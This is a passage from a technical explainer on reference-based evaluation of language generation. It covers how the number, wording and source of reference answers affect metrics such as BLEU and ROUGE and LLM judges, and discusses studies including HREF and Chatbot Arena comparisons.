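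The extra references also corrected how BLEU-2 ranked people against programs. With one reference, it scored three of the four programs above people, whose replies are more varied and so less likely to resemble any particular reference. With several references, people scored 0.16 and the best program 0.11. But even with several references, Vector Extrema, which had the highest correlation in the table, scored one program slightly above people (0.619 against 0.613).

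A set of references can also show whether a program can give more than one good reply. Gupta and colleagues had each program write five replies, scored each reference by its similarity to the closest reply, and averaged the scores. With BLEU-2 as the similarity measure, this average had a correlation of 0.21 with human ratings of diversity. The usual measure, the share of distinct word pairs in the replies, had a correlation of −0.13, probably because it rewards varied wording even when the replies make no sense.

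The correlation between the measures' scores and human ratings of quality rose steeply up to three to five references, then slowly up to about seven, and leveled off at around eight. But it stayed low throughout. With five references, no measure had a Pearson correlation above 0.30 with the ratings, so each accounted for at most 9% of the variation in them.

### Why the gain levels off

Suppose that a share p of people would give a certain kind of reply, such as a promise to bring the check. One person's reference is of some other kind with probability 1 − p, and k people's references are all of other kinds with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that the references include the kind in question is therefore

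coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this to an invented request with three common kinds of reply, each given by 20% of people, and twenty rare kinds, each given by 2%. The last row shows the chance that the references already include the kind of reply a new person gives.

| Number of references | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common kind (p = 0.2) | 20% | 49% | 67% | 83% | 99% |
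| A rare kind (p = 0.02) | 2% | 6% | 10% | 15% | 33% |
| A new person's reply | 13% | 32% | 44% | 56% | 73% |

Coverage in the last row levels off much as the correlations did. The first five references cover 44% of replies and the next three add only 12 points, because by then most new references repeat a common kind of reply. With eight references, 44% of the replies that people would write are still not covered. Gupta and colleagues concluded from their plateau that four to eight references cover the possible replies sufficiently. The illustration supports only the weaker conclusion that a ninth reference adds too little coverage to justify the work of collecting it. Reaching 90% coverage takes 11 references for a common kind of reply and 114 for a rare one.

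The formula assumes the references come from independent people. In the DailyDialog experiment, one worker wrote all four new replies to a context and had to make them different, so they probably covered the common kinds of reply faster than the formula predicts. The right number of references also depends on the context. Gupta and colleagues point out that "Would you like to dance?" allows fewer replies than "What did you do yesterday?", and suggest spending more of the budget on open questions like the second.

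The measures may also cause part of the plateau. A reference of the right kind does little to help BLEU if its words differ from the output's.

### Rewording the references

Different wording is the easier problem to fix, because it takes little effort to have a language model reword a reference in many ways. Translation researchers had already used paraphrased references, and in 2023 two groups tried generating them with large language models.

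Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, had GPT-3.5 rewrite each reference under ten instructions, such as changing the order, the voice or the level of formality. On Chinese-to-English translations, this raised Kendall's tau between BLEU and human ratings of single segments from 0.145 to 0.194. COMET, a learned metric, gained much less (0.356 to 0.368), presumably because it already accounts for many paraphrases. Most measures of summaries and image captions improved too. The varied instructions helped more than a plain request to paraphrase, with an average gain over six measures of 0.029 rather than 0.017. Gains for the neural metrics leveled off as references were added, and Tang and colleagues suggest that more than 20 may not be worth adding.

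*Evaluation of Question Generation Needs More References* (Oh, Go and colleagues, 2023) applies the same method to programs that write quiz questions about a text, using ChatGPT to paraphrase the reference questions. One program asked "What is the definition of sustainable energy?" when the reference was "What does it mean if energy is sustainable?". Its question scored zero on four-word BLEU, but one of the paraphrases matched it exactly and raised the score to 1. Over the whole dataset, adding paraphrases raised BLEU's correlation with human ratings from 0.20 to 0.36. For BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.50. The benefit leveled off at about five paraphrases.

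Paraphrases help only if they raise the scores of good outputs more than those of bad ones. They raised BLEU scores by 0.227 for questions that people had accepted and by 0.035 for questions they had rejected. The two increases were nearly the same for METEOR (0.103 and 0.094) and for BLEURT (0.040 and 0.037). A poor paraphraser can make a metric worse. METEOR's correlation fell from 0.34 to 0.30 when an older program wrote the paraphrases.

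In the coverage formula, a paraphrase improves the chance of recognizing a kind of answer that is already among the references, but adds no new kind. For example, a hundred rewordings of "ok, how was everything?" will not include a promise to bring the check. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot account for good questions that have a different answer from the reference.

More recent work shows that the effect of adding references depends heavily on whether they differ in content. In *Impact of Enriched Meaning Representations for Language Generation in Dialogue Tasks*, Vázquez and Torres (2026) trained GPT-2, a small model, to turn lists of facts and intentions into sentences. One of their datasets contains restaurant descriptions, and every reference for an input has to convey the same facts. One input has 46 references, nearly all of which say in different words that Loch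 Fyne is a family-friendly restaurant serving English food. On this dataset, scores hardly changed with the number of references.

On two other datasets, one of bookings and travel information and one of health coaching, scores fell clearly as the number of references grew. An input in these datasets may specify only an intention, such as saying goodbye, which has 5,394 references, including "Thanks for using our system today!" and "You have a good day too." Scores fell because Vázquez and Torres averaged the similarities to the references instead of taking the highest. The results do not show that the extra references made the evaluation worse, because they do not measure how well the scores agree with people's judgments.

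### The closest reference or the average

When a good answer's score is averaged over all references, every good alternative it does not resemble lowers that score. In the health-coaching data, the model answered "Sure." where the input called for agreement. The 91 references included "Absolutely", "Right" and "I totally understand", and the answer's average BLEURT score against them was 0.09. If an answer is scored only against its closest reference, adding an alternative can never lower its score.

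A second problem with averages is that they can favor an unacceptable output. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Multi-Reference Evaluation for Efficient and Robust Assessment of Phrase Break Annotations*, tested ways of marking where a computer voice should pause in a Korean sentence. Several patterns of pauses are often acceptable, and they note that the pattern with the highest average similarity may not be one of them. Suppose a speaker can pause after the third word or after the fifth, but not both. Under F1, which combines precision and recall as BERTScore does, a single pause after the third word scores 1 against one reference and 0 against the other, for an average of 0.5. A pattern with both pauses scores 0.67 against each, so it has the higher average even though it is unacceptable. Using only the score against the closest reference would rank the single pause higher.

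Park and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 write several patterns for each sentence, and accepted a candidate if it was identical to any of them. For candidates that people had rated 5 out of 5, matching against one expert's pattern gave an acceptance rate about 13 points below that of human judges. Matching against several model-written patterns reduced the difference to under 2 points. These references were new answers rather than paraphrases, so they could cover more of the acceptable answers. Chang and colleagues apply a similar idea to chat requests, with up to five model-written references.

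The results for translation also favor the closest reference, at least for single segments. When Tang and colleagues switched from the closest reference to the average, the mean gain of 0.029 for Chinese-to-English became a loss of 0.011. The switch mattered less for ranking whole systems, where the average still did better than a single reference. BLEU's rule, which lets an output match runs of words from different references, performed about as well as taking the closest one.

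If an output is scored only against its closest reference, one bad reference is enough to give a bad answer a high score, and each added reference raises the chance of including a bad one. Scores also rise with the number of references, whatever the quality of the output. Gupta and colleagues warn that this applies to dull replies too, so scores from test sets with different numbers of references are not comparable.

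Even unlimited references would not solve this. As k grows, coverage approaches 100% for every kind of answer that people give, including lazy and mistaken ones. If "I don't know" is among the references, it scores as high as the most helpful reply. An excellent answer that nobody would think of has p = 0, so no number of human references will include it. Averaging over unlimited references creates a different problem by rewarding answers for being typical. Both methods measure how closely an answer resembles what people write, which is related to quality but not the same. *Reference-Based Analysis of Coherence and Diversity in Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) found that texts with more human-like patterns of coherence and diversity tended to get better ratings, but the strength of the link depended on the choice of references. The sample was small, and agreement between its two annotators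 was limited.

### Summaries: a different reference, a different winner

The number of references matters less if any reasonable set gives the same result. *References Matter* (Casola, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three collections of texts for which several people had written summaries. SummEval has eleven summaries for each of 100 news articles, GUMSum has five for each of 48 documents from twelve genres, and DUC2004 has 489 news stories, most with four summaries of up to 75 characters.

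They first scored each human summary against the other human summaries of the same text. Good references should score well against each other, but the average ROUGE-L score was only 25 to 29 out of 100. On SummEval, the best and worst human summaries of an article were typically about 35 points apart on ROUGE-1, which counts matching single words, while the model-written summaries for the same article spanned less than 20 points. Differences between equally legitimate references can therefore be larger than the differences between systems a test is meant to detect.

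Averaging over many articles should reduce this noise. To test whether it reduces it enough, Casola and colleagues picked one reference at random for each text, ranked the systems, and repeated this 100 times. The table gives the average Kendall's tau between pairs of these rankings. It measures how consistently a metric ranks the systems when the references change, not whether its rankings match human judgments.

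| Measure | SummEval (20 systems) | GUMSum (4 systems) | DUC2004 (4 systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| BLEU | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.88 |
| METEOR | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| BLEURT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

A tau of 0.51 means that two rankings disagree on about a quarter of the pairs of systems. A researcher who compares two systems on SummEval with ROUGE-1 and one reference per article could therefore easily get the opposite result with other references. This setup is common. ROUGE appeared in 79% of the summarization papers that Casola and colleagues surveyed from three conferences in 2023 and 2024, and most datasets have only one reference per text. With BLEURT, the rankings disagreed on only about 7% of pairs. The other two columns are less reliable because four systems make only six pairs, and the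 high values for DUC2004 may be due to its very short summaries.

More references made the rankings steadier. On SummEval, ROUGE scored against the closest reference needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore with one. ROUGE-L averaged across references needed only four, so averaging has an advantage here that it lacks when the aim is to recognize a single good answer. Some of this improvement would occur even if the additional references contained nothing useful, because two random sets of eight references drawn from the same eleven must share at least five, which makes their rankings more alike.

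Stable rankings also don't guarantee accuracy. With one reference, BLEURT gave the most stable rankings on SummEval but typically agreed less with human ratings of single summaries than ROUGE did. With more references, it agreed with them more than ROUGE did. All the measures correlated only weakly with human ratings of single summaries, and which one was best depended on whether the raters were judging coherence, consistency with the source, fluency or relevance.

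Adding references consistently raised correlations with human ratings on SummEval, but on GUMSum, the only other collection with such ratings, it made no difference or lowered them slightly. The SummEval ratings covered 16 systems from 2017 to 2019. The GUMSum ratings covered four modern language models, which all averaged above 4 out of 5, leaving little difference in quality for any measure to detect. The GUMSum references also resemble each other more, probably because their writers followed strict guidelines, so each one adds less that is new.

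Some of those language models also wrote summaries as good as the human references. Claude 3.5's summaries scored at least as high as the human ones on all four criteria, and annotators chose them as the best for 17% of documents, compared with 9% for the average human summary. As with translation, similarity to human references cannot show which model writes better than people do, even with more references.

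The source of a reference matters as well as the number of references. SummEval's original references are highlights that researchers copied from news websites, and the ten added later are summaries that researchers asked people to write. Casola and colleagues used word-matching measures to score the highlights against those ten summaries, and the highlights ranked below the output of nearly every system. A tester who keeps only the original reference therefore relies on the least typical of the eleven.

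### One human reply as the reference

If the number of references needed depends on how much good answers vary, one should be enough where they vary little. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) argue that this holds for conversations with a practical purpose, such as tutoring or customer service. Their dataset, UPHELD, has 800 conversations, most written by professional script writers. Language models wrote alternatives to the human turns, and five annotators rated how similar each alternative was to the original in content and in style, and whether it was a reasonable continuation.

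The case for a single reference depends on how many good answers a question has. There are many good answers to which salads someone likes, but far fewer to how to make a Caesar salad. To measure this difference, Subasic and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 open-ended questions twice each and write two continuations for each of 100 turns from UPHELD. GPT-4o then judged the two versions similar in content for 74% of the open-ended questions and 93% of the UPHELD turns.

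Under the coverage formula, 93% is a strong result. If answers fall into kinds with shares p₁, p₂, …, two independent answers are of the same kind with probability p₁² + p₂² + …, which is never more than the largest share. So GPT-4o must give its most common kind of answer at least 93% of the time on average. If people's answers were equally uniform, a second reference would add very little.

But the experiment measures how much GPT-4o's replies vary, not how much people's do. Subasic and colleagues argue that human replies would be even more consistent, because sampling from a model adds randomness. However, Casola and colleagues found that summaries by different language models were much more alike than summaries by different people, which suggests the opposite. The experiment also used only GPT-4o to judge similarity. A better test would have several writers continue the same conversations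 independently.

The labels also show that a reply can differ from the reference and still be good. In one conversation, a user with a broken printer asks how to check whether it is the default printer. The human-written reference names the right menu on Windows and Mac, while the model's reply gives fuller instructions and suggests a next step. An annotator called the model's reply reasonable but gave it 3 out of 5 for content and the lowest score for style. Both scores measure similarity to one person's reply, so they are a poor guide to which reply would help the user more.

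In the main results, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on other UPHELD conversations scored about 40% higher on content and style than the older models without that training, which shows that it learned to write like the script writers. Ratings for reasonableness, which don't depend on resemblance to the reference, were nearly the same for all models. Subasic and colleagues see this as a sign that evaluation without references misses the finer points of conversation. It could also mean that nearly all the replies were acceptable, and that a yes-or-no label was too coarse to show which were better.

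The same issue affects their comparison of automatic measures. Similarity between sentence vectors correlated at 0.58 with the content labels, against 0.40 for the best LLM judge. But those labels record similarity to the human reply, so they favor measures that use that reply over judges that work without a reference.

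## Eleven instruction tasks: a different method for each

Studies of translation, conversation and summaries use different data, raters and measures, so their results can differ for reasons unrelated to the task. HREF, a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, avoids most of this problem. *Human Response-Guided Evaluation of Instruction Following in Language Models* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the benchmark, tested the same methods on eleven kinds of task with the same group of annotators.

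Their test set has 438 prompts, each with a human-written answer. For eight of the tasks, the researchers took prompts and answers from No Robots, an existing collection of human-written examples. For the other three (fact checking, combining several documents, and reasoning over numerical data), they hired experts to write both. For each prompt, they then drew four responses from a pool of 32 language models and paired each with a response from Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. This gave the 1,752 pairs mentioned earlier, each with four human votes. The annotators did not see the human-written answers, so a poor answer could not bias their votes the way poor references have biased raters of translations.

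The LLM judges were GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, both from 2023, and two sizes of Llama 3.1, from July 2024. All are now far behind the best models, which probably need less help from a reference.

### Where the human answer helped

Llama 3.1 70B, the larger of the two Llama judges, agreed with people most often. The table shows its agreement rate when it had only the prompt and the two responses, and when it also had the human answer. In the second case, its instructions were to use that answer to check whether a response follows the request, sounds natural and is accurate. The last column shows how often one annotator agreed with the majority of the other three.

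| Task | Example | Without human answer | With human answer | Change | One annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed questions | Name the first anesthetic, given a passage about it | 64.8% | 73.0% | +8.2 | 71.9% |
| Numerical reasoning | Work out the rise in sales from a table | 66.8% | 73.8% | +7.0 | 74.3% |
| Generation | Write a poem about tacos | 64.1% | 70.3% | +6.2 | 66.3% |
| Extraction | List the sizes of ticks mentioned in a text | 69.7% | 75.6% | +5.9 | 73.8% |
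| Combining documents | Decide from reviews whether a restaurant suits a date | 63.5% | 66.0% | +2.5 | 62.8% |
| Classification | Say whether a poem's title sounds childish or mature | 66.0% | 68.1% | +2.1 | 69.8% |
| Rewriting | Put a sentence into the active voice | 73.4% | 75.4% | +2.0 | 69.9% |
| Summarization | Summarize a passage in one sentence | 68.0% | 66.9% | −1.1 | 63.4% |
| Brainstorming | Suggest what to look for when buying a car | 65.3% | 62.5% | −2.8 | 62.6% |
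| Open questions | Say whether tomatoes contain MSG | 58.5% | 55.3% | −3.2 | 59.5% |
| Fact checking | Name the five most cited AI papers of 2022 | 69.0% | 64.0% | −5.0 | 71.0% |
| All pairs | | 66.2% | 67.9% | +1.7 | 67.0% |

The human answer helped on seven tasks, by 4.8 points on average, and hurt on four, by 3.0 on average. The largest gain was on closed questions, where the judge without the human answer did slightly worse than a rule that always picks the shorter response (65.6%). With the human answer, the judge agreed with the majority more often than an individual annotator did.

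Lyu and colleagues explain part of this pattern by how easy an answer is to verify. Answers to closed questions, extraction, classification and numerical reasoning tasks tend to be easy to check, and both people and automatic methods agree more on them. Responses to brainstorming, open questions, summarization and requests to combine documents vary in content, detail and tone, which people weigh differently. But this does not explain why the human answer helped on poems and other new writing, where a good response need not resemble the reference at all.

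The other judges make the pattern clearer. The next table shows how many points each judge gained or lost when it received the human answer.

| Task | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Smaller Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed questions | +8.2 | +8.3 | +4.2 | −2.3 |
| Numerical reasoning | +7.0 | +3.3 | +0.7 | −0.7 |
| Generation | +6.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 | −3.0 |
| Extraction | +5.9 | +1.5 | +3.1 | +1.0 |
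| Combining documents | +2.5 | +4.8 | −2.0 | −3.8 |
| Classification | +2.1 | +5.4 | +5.6 | −2.3 |
| Rewriting | +2.0 | +1.5 | 0.0 | −1.3 |
| Summarization | −1.1 | +5.7 | +2.5 | −3.2 |
| Brainstorming | −2.8 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −3.4 |
| Open questions | −3.2 | +4.2 | +1.7 | −2.4 |
| Fact checking | −5.0 | +3.5 | +2.8 | +4.7 |

The human answer helped all three larger judges on closed questions, numerical reasoning, extraction and classification, the four tasks with answers that are easy to check. On generation, it helped only Llama 3.1 70B. On the four tasks where it hurt Llama 3.1 70B, it helped GPT-4 and either helped GPT-4 Turbo or made no difference. A developer therefore can't conclude from the first table that references are harmful for, say, summaries in general.

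Lyu and colleagues also noticed that the GPT judges gained on open questions, summarization and fact checking while the Llama judges did not, and concluded that models differ in how well they use a human answer. They suggest that the smaller Llama, which lost 1.9 points overall, is not capable enough to use a human answer properly. Fact checking doesn't fit this explanation, because the smaller Llama gained almost as much there as the larger one lost.

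### Why a good answer might mislead a judge

The HREF results show where agreement fell but not what went wrong in the judge's comparisons. Later experiments suggest two possible causes.

For summaries, the cause may be the one-to-many problem. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had an LLM judge look for errors in summaries of news articles. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of wrong sentences the judge flags and the share of correct sentences it doesn't flag, so chance is 0.5. Balanced accuracy was 0.769 when the judge had the article, and 0.618 when it also had a correct human-written summary. Adding the summary raised the share of correct sentences it flagged from 31% to 70%. They attribute this to the judge treating a true sentence as unsupported if the human summary leaves that fact out, even though the article contains it.

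The same researchers found the opposite on questions with a single correct answer, where adding the reference answer to the source text raised balanced accuracy by 0.051. They conclude that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer and hurts when it is one of many.

This fits the results for Llama 3.1 70B, though the summary experiment used one collection and one judge, and its effect was far larger than the 1.1 points in HREF. The type of judgment may explain the difference in size. A judge that compares two summaries may wrongly object to facts in both, and the two mistakes can cancel out, which can't happen when a judge checks one sentence at a time. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also compared pairs of summaries. Using HREF's two prompts, eleven judges with downloadable weights agreed with people 70.8% of the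 time on average, both with a reference and without one. The summaries followed specific instructions about length, style or focus, which leaves less room for good summaries to differ.

Fact checking probably needs a different explanation, because a factual claim is usually either right or wrong. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that LLM judges often fail to follow a reference answer that conflicts with what they learned in training, though it tested only question answering, with deliberately swapped reference answers. If this is the cause, the conflict must also have disrupted the judge's comparisons, because a judge that ignored the human answer would have kept its original 69.0%.

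The human answers were probably not at fault. Choosing by embedding similarity to the human answer agreed with people on 71.5% of fact-checking pairs, more than any LLM judge did, so the answers contained useful information that Llama 3.1 70B did not use. The drop could also be due to chance. The agreement rates for fact checking are all multiples of a quarter of a point, which implies about 100 pairs from 25 prompts, so a five-point drop amounts to a different result on only five pairs.

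### Choosing a method for each task

No method was best on every task, so Lyu and colleagues built a composite that uses, for each task, whichever of four methods had the highest agreement rate: the judge alone, the judge with the human answer, embedding similarity to the human answer, or ROUGE. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the composite gives the judge the human answer on the seven tasks where this helped. The table shows the four methods' agreement rates on the other four tasks, with the selected method in bold. It also includes the rule that always picks the shorter response, which was not a candidate for the composite.

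| Task | Judge alone | Judge with human answer | Embedding similarity | ROUGE | Shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | **65.3%** | 62.5% | 48.4% | 52.4% | 43.8% |
| Summarization | **68.0%** | 66.9% | 61.0% | 55.0% | 56.6% |
| Open questions | 58.5% | 55.3% | **60.5%** | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| Fact checking | 69.0% | 64.0% | **71.5%** | 70.3% | 57.8% |

The composite therefore uses the human answer on nine of the eleven tasks. On open questions and fact checking, the human answer made the judge worse, but the best candidate method was a simpler program that measured similarity to that same answer. So whether a reference suits a task can depend on how the measure uses it.

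Overall, the composite agreed with people 69.4% of the time, 1.5 points more than the judge that was given the human answer on every task. The Allen Institute then adopted the composite for the full HREF benchmark, which has 4,258 new prompts with human-written answers. In *Tulu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used it to evaluate the institute's own models.

### How much of the gain is real

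The 1.5-point lead over using the human answer for every task overstates the composite's advantage, because Lyu and colleagues chose its methods and measured its agreement on the same pairs. Some methods will have won a task by luck, which inflates the composite's score.

To estimate the size of this effect, suppose two methods are equally good on every task, but exactly one of them is right on 20% of the pairs. With about 160 pairs in the average task, chance alone will make their measured agreement rates differ by about 2.8 points on a typical task. Picking the higher-scoring method on each task will then seem to gain about 1.4 points over using either method throughout, although the true gain is zero.

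This is close to the lead Lyu and colleagues report. It does not prove that their lead is due to luck, since some differences between methods were much larger than chance would explain. On brainstorming, for example, embedding similarity was 17 points behind the judge alone. But on nine of the eleven tasks, the selected method beat the runner-up by less than four points. The lead is also smaller than the effect of a minor prompt change. In another of their tests, replacing the two worked examples in the judge's prompt lowered agreement from 68.4% to 66.2%.

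Applying the choices made for one judge to another is a partial check on them. Counting all tasks equally, removing the human answer from the prompt on the four tasks where it hurt Llama 3.1 70B raises that judge's average by 1.1 points. But the same change lowers GPT-4's average by 1.2 points and GPT-4 Turbo's by 0.6, so this choice did not carry over to either GPT judge. The composite's full set of choices, which includes embedding similarity on open questions and fact checking, raises GPT-4's average by 1.2 points and GPT-4 Turbo's by 0.6. Embedding similarity may therefore be a real improvement over these judges on at least one of those two tasks.

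Choosing the methods on half of the prompts and measuring agreement on the other half would be a better test, as would collecting votes on new prompts. The full benchmark's 4,258 prompts do not provide such a test because they have no human votes.

### The problem with open questions

On open questions, always picking the shorter response agreed with people 61.6% of the time. That is more than any of the four judges, with or without the human answer, and slightly more than embedding similarity (60.5%) or an individual annotator (59.5%). The composite's method for this task is therefore no better than a rule that ignores the content of the responses. If the human answers to these questions were mostly short, embedding similarity may partly work by favoring short responses. On fact checking, similarity must capture more than length, since it beat the same rule by almost 14 points.

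The benchmark's results for 37 models add to the doubt. gpt4all-13b-snoozy, a small early chatbot, had a win rate of 90.2% against Llama 3.1 405B on open questions and 9.9% over all tasks. When the developers of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 trained it on preference data, its win rate on open questions fell from 95.1% to 56.9%, while its overall win rate rose from 23.6% to 42.8%. A plausible explanation is that the training made the model's answers longer or changed their style, so that they looked less like the human ones. It's unlikely that the training made the model much worse at answering simple questions and better at most other things.

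Mistral Large, one of the two models tied for first place overall, had a win rate of only 58.8% on open questions. Lyu and colleagues use this as an example of why testers should look at each task separately. But the low score may reflect the method more than the model. Separate scores are useful only if the method for each task is reliable, though an average over all tasks would have hidden the problem with open questions.

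### Judges released since

Later work has mostly tested the tasks where a reference had already helped. Shi and colleagues reused 355 of HREF's pairs, all from classification, closed questions, extraction, generation and rewriting. They left out brainstorming and open questions partly because these are more subjective, and they left out summarization because another of their datasets covered it.

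Shi and colleagues used references written by GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, instead of the human answers. With HREF's own prompts, adding a reference raised the average agreement of their eleven judges from 77.3% to 79.2%, and a prompt with more explicit instructions for using the reference raised it to 82.7%. These rates cannot be compared with those in the tables above because they used a selection of pairs and scored agreement differently.

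References had mixed results when GPT-4o was the judge. With HREF's prompts, a reference raised its agreement from 85.3% to 88.8%. But GPT-4o did best, at 92.8%, with another prompt and no reference. The more explicit prompt with a reference reached 90.7%. GPT-4o had written these references itself, so they gave it no new facts. A person's answer might have helped, especially on questions that GPT-4o gets wrong.

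### Human and model answers as references

Lyu and colleagues also tested whether a model could replace the people who write references. They repeated the experiment using GPT-4 Turbo's answers to the same prompts in place of the human ones. All four LLM judges agreed with people more often when they had the human answers, but embedding similarity and ROUGE worked better with the model's answers.

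The researchers attribute the second result to style. Language models write more like each other than like people, which affects measures that rely on surface similarity. When two model responses are compared with a human-written reference, much of their distance from it reflects style and has little to do with which response is better. A model-written reference removes some of that distance, so differences in content may count for more, which would be a good reason for agreement to improve.

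The advantage of human answers for LLM judges is harder to explain, because the same judges all strongly preferred model responses to the human answers when Lyu and colleagues had them compare the two directly. The researchers suspect that the judges favor the style of model-written text and overlook qualities people care about, such as correctness. But the annotators never compared human answers with model responses, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have disagreed with the judges.

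As with translation, a reference need not be better than the responses to be useful. A judge can take a date or a total from a plainly written answer and use it to find an error in a more polished one. The human answers also reduced Llama 3.1 70B's preference for long responses, so that it chose the longer response only 1.4 percentage points more often than the shorter one. If these judges instead compared each model's response directly against the human answer, they would prefer nearly every model's response, and the win rates would barely separate good models from mediocre ones.

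GPT-4 Turbo wrote all the model references in this comparison, so human answers may not keep their advantage over references from today's much stronger models.

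## Chat requests: references written by stronger models

In the HREF tests, the model that wrote the references was older than some of the models being judged. Two later studies of general chat requests used references from clearly stronger models. Chang and colleagues used BLEU to compare chatbot responses from 2023 with references by leading models of 2025. Shi and colleagues gave weaker LLM judges reference answers by GPT-4o. Both groups then used their method to train models, which is a harder test than measuring agreement with people because training can reward a model for answers that score well without being good.

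### BLEU and the votes of chatbot users

The response pairs from Chatbot Arena cover whatever users asked, from trivia to role-play. Chang and colleagues left out ties and very short or long texts, then had nine language models answer every prompt to provide references. They dropped prompts that any of the nine refused, which left 889 pairs. For each pair, they used BLEU to pick the response that scored higher against the references. The table compares this method with always picking the longer response and with two reward models trained on carefully selected human preferences.

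| Method | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model | 60.9% |
| Longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by different models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

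The paper gives 77.6% for the larger reward model in its results but 75.6% in its introduction. If BLEU and the reward model pick different responses on a fifth of the pairs, the gap between their agreement rates has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The 1.4-point gap from the lower figure could then easily be chance, but the 3.4-point gap from the higher figure probably could not. Even with the higher figure, BLEU with five references achieves almost three quarters of the reward model's lead over the length rule.

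This is surprising for a measure that scored the wrong answer higher in the leap-year example. But two chatbots' responses usually differ by much more than one digit, and the better one probably shares more facts, terms and layout with a good reference. For example, one user asked for the world population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. The reference had a heading for each language and the figure 6.1 billion. The response with matching headings and the same figure scored 0.18, and the other scored 0.10.

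ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed with users about as often as BLEU did. Averaging scores from BLEU and a reward model on a common scale worked better than using either alone, so their errors must partly differ.

### Long references

With the weakest writer's references, BLEU did worse than the length rule, so the quality of a reference matters. But references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest writers, did worse than Claude's. They were also 4.5 times as long as the responses on average, compared with 1.6 times for Claude's. Across writers, the more the references differed in length from the responses, the less BLEU tended to agree with users (a correlation of −0.78).

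Chang and colleagues suggest that longer texts contain more unmatched runs of words, which obscure the informative matches. The brevity penalty is another explanation. The table shows how it applies to two invented responses, one of 100 words and one of 130.

| Length of reference | Multiplier, 100-word response | Multiplier, 130-word response | Precision the shorter response needs to win |
|---|---|---|---|
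| 100 words | 1 | 1 | Any higher precision |
| 160 words | 0.55 | 0.79 | 1.4 times as high |
| 450 words | 0.03 | 0.09 | 2.8 times as high |

With the longest reference, BLEU will nearly always score the longer response higher, regardless of content. Its agreement with users should then move toward 65.1%, the agreement reached by always choosing the longer response.

Using several references may help partly by fixing this problem, because BLEU bases the penalty on the reference closest in length to the response. It also helped because the added references came from better models. Chang and colleagues began with Gemini and DeepSeek-V3, and added Claude only as the fourth model. Five references gained only about two points over one reference from a well-chosen model.

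### Good on writing, poor on mathematics

Chang and colleagues used a small language model to sort the prompts from 18,219 pairs into six domains, with Claude's answers as references. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because the same answer can be written in many ways. For example, a response that ends in "0.5" gets no credit for matching a reference that ends in "1/2".

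The result for writing is surprising because good answers vary most there. Summaries and edits, which are constrained by a source text, make up only an eighth of the category, so they can't explain it. Users may mostly vote on whether a response has the right form and covers what they asked for, and a good reference shares those features even if it tells a different story. The reward models may also be weak on writing, which would make it easier for BLEU to come close to them.

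### Telling a judge how to use the reference

An LLM judge can recognize that 0.5 and 1/2 are equal, so it should make better use of the same reference. Shi and colleagues tested their eleven judges (7 to 72 billion parameters) on 1,385 pairs of responses from five datasets. GPT-4o wrote one reference for each prompt. Each judge saw every pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the response it reads first.

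The researchers wrote two prompts for using the reference. With RefEval, which describes the reference as an effective and correct answer, the judge decides which response is better. The judge is instructed to check facts against the reference, notice how it follows the instruction, and mark down material that goes beyond it. With RefMatch, the judge decides which response is more similar to the reference, provided that the response does what the instruction requires.

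The second column of the table shows results for the same researchers' prompt without a reference. The last column shows the best result of any prompt that did not use GPT-4o's answer.

| Dataset | No reference | RefMatch | RefEval | Best without GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar-Natural (ordinary instructions) | 83.4% | 84.6% | 86.8% | 85.5% |
| LLMBar-Adversarial (the worse response looks attractive) | 67.8% | 74.1% | 74.9% | 71.5% |
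| MT-Bench (conversations) | 70.9% | 76.3% | 76.7% | 76.5% |
| InstruSum (summaries to order) | 71.0% | 72.9% | 74.5% | 71.0% |
| HREF (five of its tasks) | 75.4% | 80.4% | 82.7% | 77.3% |
| Average | 73.7% | 77.7% | 79.1% | 74.6% |

RefEval raised accuracy over the baseline on all five datasets, by 5.4 points on average. The average gain over the best of the other prompts is 4.5 points, but the gain on MT-Bench is only 0.2, so most of the apparent gain on MT-Bench comes from the weak baseline.

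Much of the benefit of a reference depends on the judge's instructions for using it. When Shi and colleagues added the reference to two older prompts that explain less about how to use it, accuracy rose by only 1.7 and 2.3 points. One of these was HREF's prompt, and more than half of RefEval's lead over it comes from the adversarial dataset. HREF's prompt also includes a question about which response the judge prefers on aesthetic grounds. That question makes sense for poems, but in the adversarial dataset it may steer the judge toward the response designed to mislead it.

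With RefMatch, a judge does roughly what BLEU does, but with a better understanding of meaning. RefMatch did worse than RefEval on every dataset. With GPT-4o as the judge, it averaged 84.6%, compared with 86.8% for using no reference and 87.6% for RefEval. A capable judge can recognize a good response that differs from the reference, but the RefMatch prompt instructs it to disregard that judgment.

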